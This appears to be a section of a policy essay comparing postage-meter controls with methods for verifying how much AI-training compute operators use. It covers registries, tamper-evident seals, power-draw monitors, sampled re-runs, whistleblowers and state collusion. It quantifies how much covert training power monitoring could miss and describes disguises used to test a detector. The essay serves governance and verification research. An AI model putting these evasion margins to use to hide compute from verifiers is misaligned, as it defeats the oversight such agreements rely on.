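The usual remedy is a sealed enclosure. A tamper-proof enclosure has to keep an intruder out, while a tamper-evident one only has to show afterwards that somebody got in. Ansari argues that tamper evidence can be enough, depending on the attacker. A company trying to avoid licence fees, or a well-funded criminal group, will probably give up if cheating costs more than complying. A state's laboratories could defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so on thousands would be implausibly expensive,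 and the seals might reveal the tampering.

Ansari thinks the more serious danger from a state is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would contain it. An enclosure cannot reveal such a flaw, since nobody has to open the enclosure.

Damage to a seal can also be accidental. Britain fitted GPS ankle tags to men it suspected of terrorism but could not prosecute. The tags tended to break off after about six months, and the government then prosecuted the men for tampering. Three of them were acquitted after the government refused to let experts examine the evidence. In a later case, a court had Ross Anderson and two colleagues wear the tags. Anderson's broke when he caught it on a radiator, and another broke during a game of football. The contractor had said the material did not suffer from fatigue fractures, but a laboratory test showed that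 it did.

A verifier of AI chips should also expect some innocent damage. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring of the suspect equipment, and only then seek a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty. This protects honest operators, but it also gives dishonest ones time to finish a training run during the inquiry.

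### Somebody else owns the meter

USPS requires the provider to own each meter, lease it out and inspect it. AI developers often own their chips, and some also design them. Google, for example, trained its first Gemini model on its own chips, so under a metering rule it could be both the operator and the company that wrote the counting firmware.

Smart electricity meters show how much ownership can matter. Governments promoted them partly to save energy. In Spain, local network companies own the meters, and they bought compatible models together for less than €50 each. In Britain, electricity retailers own the meters, and they earn more when customers use more electricity. *Monitoring and Metering* counts Spain's programme as a success and Britain's as a failure. An AI developer that owned its compute meter would have a stronger conflict of interest than the British retailers, because the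 meter could stop its work.

A separate provider may still be dishonest. Britain paid two contractors, Serco and G4S, to run its ankle tags. Both charged the government for tagging people who were in prison, abroad or dead. Serco later paid a fine of £19.2 million, and G4S paid £44.4 million. USPS's yearly independent audit of each provider addresses the same risk.

Nvidia has started to take on a few of a provider's duties. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that the US Commerce Department can audit them. But Nvidia does not own the chips after selling them, and the announcement does not mention measuring how much they compute.

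A chip registry could replace another part of what ownership gave USPS. It would track every advanced chip by a unique identifier from the factory to its destruction, as postal providers track meters. Ansari considers this achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023.

Baker and colleagues would have inspectors check random samples of chips against the registry, with help from video cameras and identifiers that are hard to copy. The samples could be small. If a company declared 100,000 chips but had secretly moved 5,000 to another site, an inspector who asked to see 100 chips chosen at random would have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one missing chip.

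Chips sold before the registry began would be hard to account for. USPS had a similar problem with its unreliable list of 83,000 missing meters. Developers could also rent chips in countries outside the scheme, a workaround that the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns about. Even an accurate registry would show only who has each chip and where it is, not how much computation it has done.

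Inspectors could count chips, examine seals and look for power supplies that bypass the electricity meters, all without new technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. But inspections take a lot of labour and can't be continuous. They also need to be unpredictable, and Rehman says the American chip-security bill does not ensure this.

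### Independent records can expose a false count

In 1994, USPS had no independent count of mail to compare with its meters, and GAO found the other controls badly weakened. For a data centre, the most obvious independent record is the electricity it uses. Earlier calculations mostly concern honest operators whose efficiency is uncertain. Two recent experiments instead tested what an operator could hide on purpose.

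In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate the largest amount of hidden computation that a record of power use could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. A schedule of work designed to use the same energy as the declared work could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity.

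The fraction fell to 0.059 under the tightest restrictions considered, such as letting the verifier rerun the declared work under the conditions it had observed.

The table applies these fractions to the 10,000-chip cluster from earlier examples, which could perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. The totals are only illustrative because they depend on the assumptions that "capacity" means this maximum and that the A100 results hold for a whole cluster of other chips.

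| Conditions | Fraction of capacity | Work that could stay hidden, 10,000 chips | Work that could stay hidden, 100,000 chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Power record alone, worst case | 1.16 | 9.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Power record alone, matched-energy schedule | at least 0.41 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Power record with the tightest restrictions | 0.059 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

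If power readings were the only check, a developer could hide a second training run on the smaller cluster as large as the 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP run in the earlier example. The tightest restrictions would reduce the compute that could be hidden there to below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but on the larger cluster it would still be more than four times the threshold.

A second experiment gave a more hopeful result. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil outside the wire to record 23.4 hours of the electric current flowing into a chip. He then trained a model to recognise two permitted states, idling and inference, and to flag anything unfamiliar. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when he disguised the training in five ways. One disguise alternated training with declared inference,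 and the model detected all 188 such episodes, typically within about three seconds.

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Kimpson tested whether a monitor could detect training, disguised in ways he devised, on a chip that was supposed to run only inference. Kimpson and colleagues calculated a limit that applies to any strategy, including untried ones. The monitor would also be less useful in a data centre that openly trains models, because hidden training might look much like declared training.

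False alarms could be a problem too. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power monitoring wrongly reports training. Kimpson had one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is too few to establish a rate, but if each chip in a 10,000-chip cluster produced alarms that often, the verifier would receive more than 1,100 an hour. The verifier might be able to ignore most of them, since a large hidden run would presumably set off alarms on many chips at once.

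#### Re-running a sample of the work

Power readings are much more informative when the verifier can also check the declared work. It can do this by using hardware it trusts to re-run randomly chosen intervals of training between saved copies of the model.

A fairly small sample can expose widespread lying. If 1 per cent of the intervals in a long run are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one:

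1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the verifier can recognise a false interval when it re-runs one, which isn't always easy. Chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, so two honest runs may not match exactly. If the verifier allows for such differences, a dishonest developer can hide some false results within the allowance. Developers can make the arithmetic repeatable, as Google DeepMind did when it trained Gemini 1, but on many chips this slows the work. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might construct a convincing record of training that never happened, and that verifiers need further tests to catch this.

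Re-running can check only the work that the developer declares. A second model trained in secret would not be in the sample, so the verifier still needs power readings or some other evidence to show that the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did.

### The post office can absorb small losses

Postal services can accept weak checks because a few letters with forged postage cost them little. But a single hidden training run could defeat the purpose of an AI agreement, even if developers reported every other run that year honestly.

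Small evasions are also a bigger problem in AI training than in postage, because a developer can combine many small pieces of training into one model, while a mailer's frauds across many small accounts remain separate small frauds. Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could have presented the training on paper as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each. Catching this would require cloud companies to share information about their customers.

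Baker and colleagues respond to the higher stakes by combining six largely independent sources of evidence. These are security features on the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. If each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation and all six were fully independent, a violator would escape detection less than 2 per cent of the time.

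But the verifier has to look for several kinds of violation, and a rational cheat will choose the one that the evidence is least likely to reveal. For example, monitoring one data centre well does not expose a second one that nobody knows about. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a whole system by its chance of catching the violation that is easiest to hide.

#### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers could report almost any kind of violation, including a secret data centre. Tips from employees exposed most of the known postage meter frauds, and AI projects involve many employees. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta named 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 to Gemini.

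Baker and colleagues describe how a formal programme might work between states. Relevant employees would regularly visit a building that the verifier controls, so that nobody could block or overhear their reports. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that a whistleblower would not stand out. On a supervised computer, the employees would read their employer's declarations about their work and say whether anything was wrong. An employee who had never heard of a violation might still notice that a declaration didn't match the project.

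Money could encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023, with each award worth 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fine. To discourage false allegations, an AI programme could pay only for those that the verifier had confirmed.

The method is weaker if only a few people know about the violation. Suppose each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one person reports it is then 94 per cent if 287 people know, but only 18 per cent if 20 do. A government could choose those 20 for their loyalty and keep them under surveillance.

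AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs, since models are doing more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies could train these models to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone who removed this training would know about the violation and might report it.

### One country's law binds everyone

USPS can cancel a mailer's permission to use a meter, seize a suspect meter and refuse the letters it has stamped. American courts can imprison those responsible. A state that suspects its treaty partner of secretly training a model has no such powers over the partner's companies. It could impose sanctions or export controls, leave the agreement or even attack, but each of these would probably harm both sides.

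The partner's government might also be helping the companies cheat. Baker and colleagues design for the case where chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI developers all work together under their government's direction. Several of the security experts they interviewed said this was unlike the threats they usually consider, because most security systems rely on at least one of these parties being honest.

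Government collusion would undermine several of the remedies at once, because the government could arrange for the chip's counter, the cloud company's bills and the registry's entries to agree. Reconciling records is useful only when the second record comes from someone outside the fraud, and there may be no such person inside the country. The verifier would need its own sensors, inspectors and intelligence sources.

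*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a neutral data centre that both states would build, inspect and guard together. The operator's own data centres would produce hashes of their code, data and models. When the verifier wanted to check something, the operator would send the original material to the neutral site, where the hashes would prove it was the same material. Both sides' tests could then run there, and only the results would leave the site. Nobody has built such a site, and the paper lists developing a realistic plan for one as future research.

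If a verifier found a violation, it would also have to decide whether the government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require governments to report violations on their own territory. A government is better placed than a foreign verifier to notice a violation, so failing to report one would suggest complicity. But a careless government would look the same as a complicit one, and a clever government might sacrifice one company to appear honest.

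### Trusted chips or checks from outside

Some researchers would put most of the effort into building AI chips whose own reports both sides can trust, while others would treat the chip as untrustworthy and focus on monitoring it from outside.

The argument for trusted chips is that they have direct access to the code and data they run, whereas with an outside device, the workload must be inferred from power and traffic. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip methods to have the smallest margin of error in the long run. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip could confirm a specific fact, such as the amount of compute used in a training run, without revealing the model itself. They also think reliable reports could make governments less inclined to extend export controls to more countries, which might give chipmakers a commercial reason to cooperate. Because new hardware takes years to reach the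 market, O'Gara and colleagues want research to begin before governments decide whether they need the hardware.

Those who favour outside checks doubt that rival states could ever trust such a chip. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so an inspector can't prove that the chip in use has no hidden functions. New features might also require both Nvidia and Huawei to cooperate. Existing security hardware has had many flaws. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found during 2024 in a group of Intel and AMD security technologies. If AI chips had flaws that software couldn't fix, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

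Outside devices can be much simpler. Harack and colleagues think focused work might get them built and installed within months. Factories could make them with older technology, possibly with both states watching, and operators could add them to chips already in use.

The experiments on power readings support the other camp's main reply, that outside measurements leave wide margins unless the verifier can also re-run the work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board likewise notes that power and bandwidth meters can't confirm what happens inside a computation. A verifier checking from outside still has to trust its sensors and the computers that analyse the data, and has to know where all the AI chips are.

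The camps overlap in practice. Harack and colleagues outline one system that uses security features already present on some AI chips and another that uses new network devices, and they suggest running both in parallel. The choice also depends on who is checking whom. A national regulator can compel a domestic chipmaker to open its designs to examination, so trusted chips suit a national regulator better than two rival states checking each other.

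Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed on whether hardware verification between states would work. The most optimistic estimate was that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic was "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues propose to narrow this range by running pilot programmes, then inviting the best available teams, perhaps including intelligence agencies, to attack the results.

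### Privacy and the abuse of power

A postage meter reveals little more than how much mail a business sends, but a device that monitors AI chips could reveal trade secrets, customers' private requests or military plans. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use such devices to increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

The main reply is to monitor less: Baker and colleagues would cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, which leaves out nearly all businesses, universities and individuals. Hashes and secure clusters could let a verifier check the covered work without reading it. Ansari accepts that these methods help but says perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension, since each method gives up some of one for the other. For example, re-running samples of inference requires storing users' requests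 for at least a few days.

States have their own secrets to protect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or size of a data centre could reveal something of strategic value. Baker and colleagues, however, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from military sites, so that later inspections would expose less.

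Some methods may be too dangerous to develop. Reliable lie detectors would make staff interviews far more useful, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend research on them because governments could easily abuse them.

The objection most relevant to a prepaid meter concerns the power to turn chips off. Most advanced chips depend on a few countries and companies, so other states would have reason to fear that a licensing scheme could be used against them. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, can't shut down a country's reactors remotely. He also reports concerns that large AI companies might use compute rules to keep out competitors, and that countries with few chips would have little say in those rules.

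The common answer is to require several governments to approve a shutdown, but this again raises the problem of how many signatures are enough. Baker and colleagues describe an alternative that would take the shutdown power away from the verifier. Chips would still need licences, but the operator would issue them from a small set of its own chips. The verifier would monitor everything those issuing chips sent and received, so it would learn of every licence, but it could not refuse one.

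That would remove most of the danger of a foreign shutdown, but the meter would no longer be useful as a limit, because the operator could top up its own balance whenever it liked, as long as the verifier was watching.
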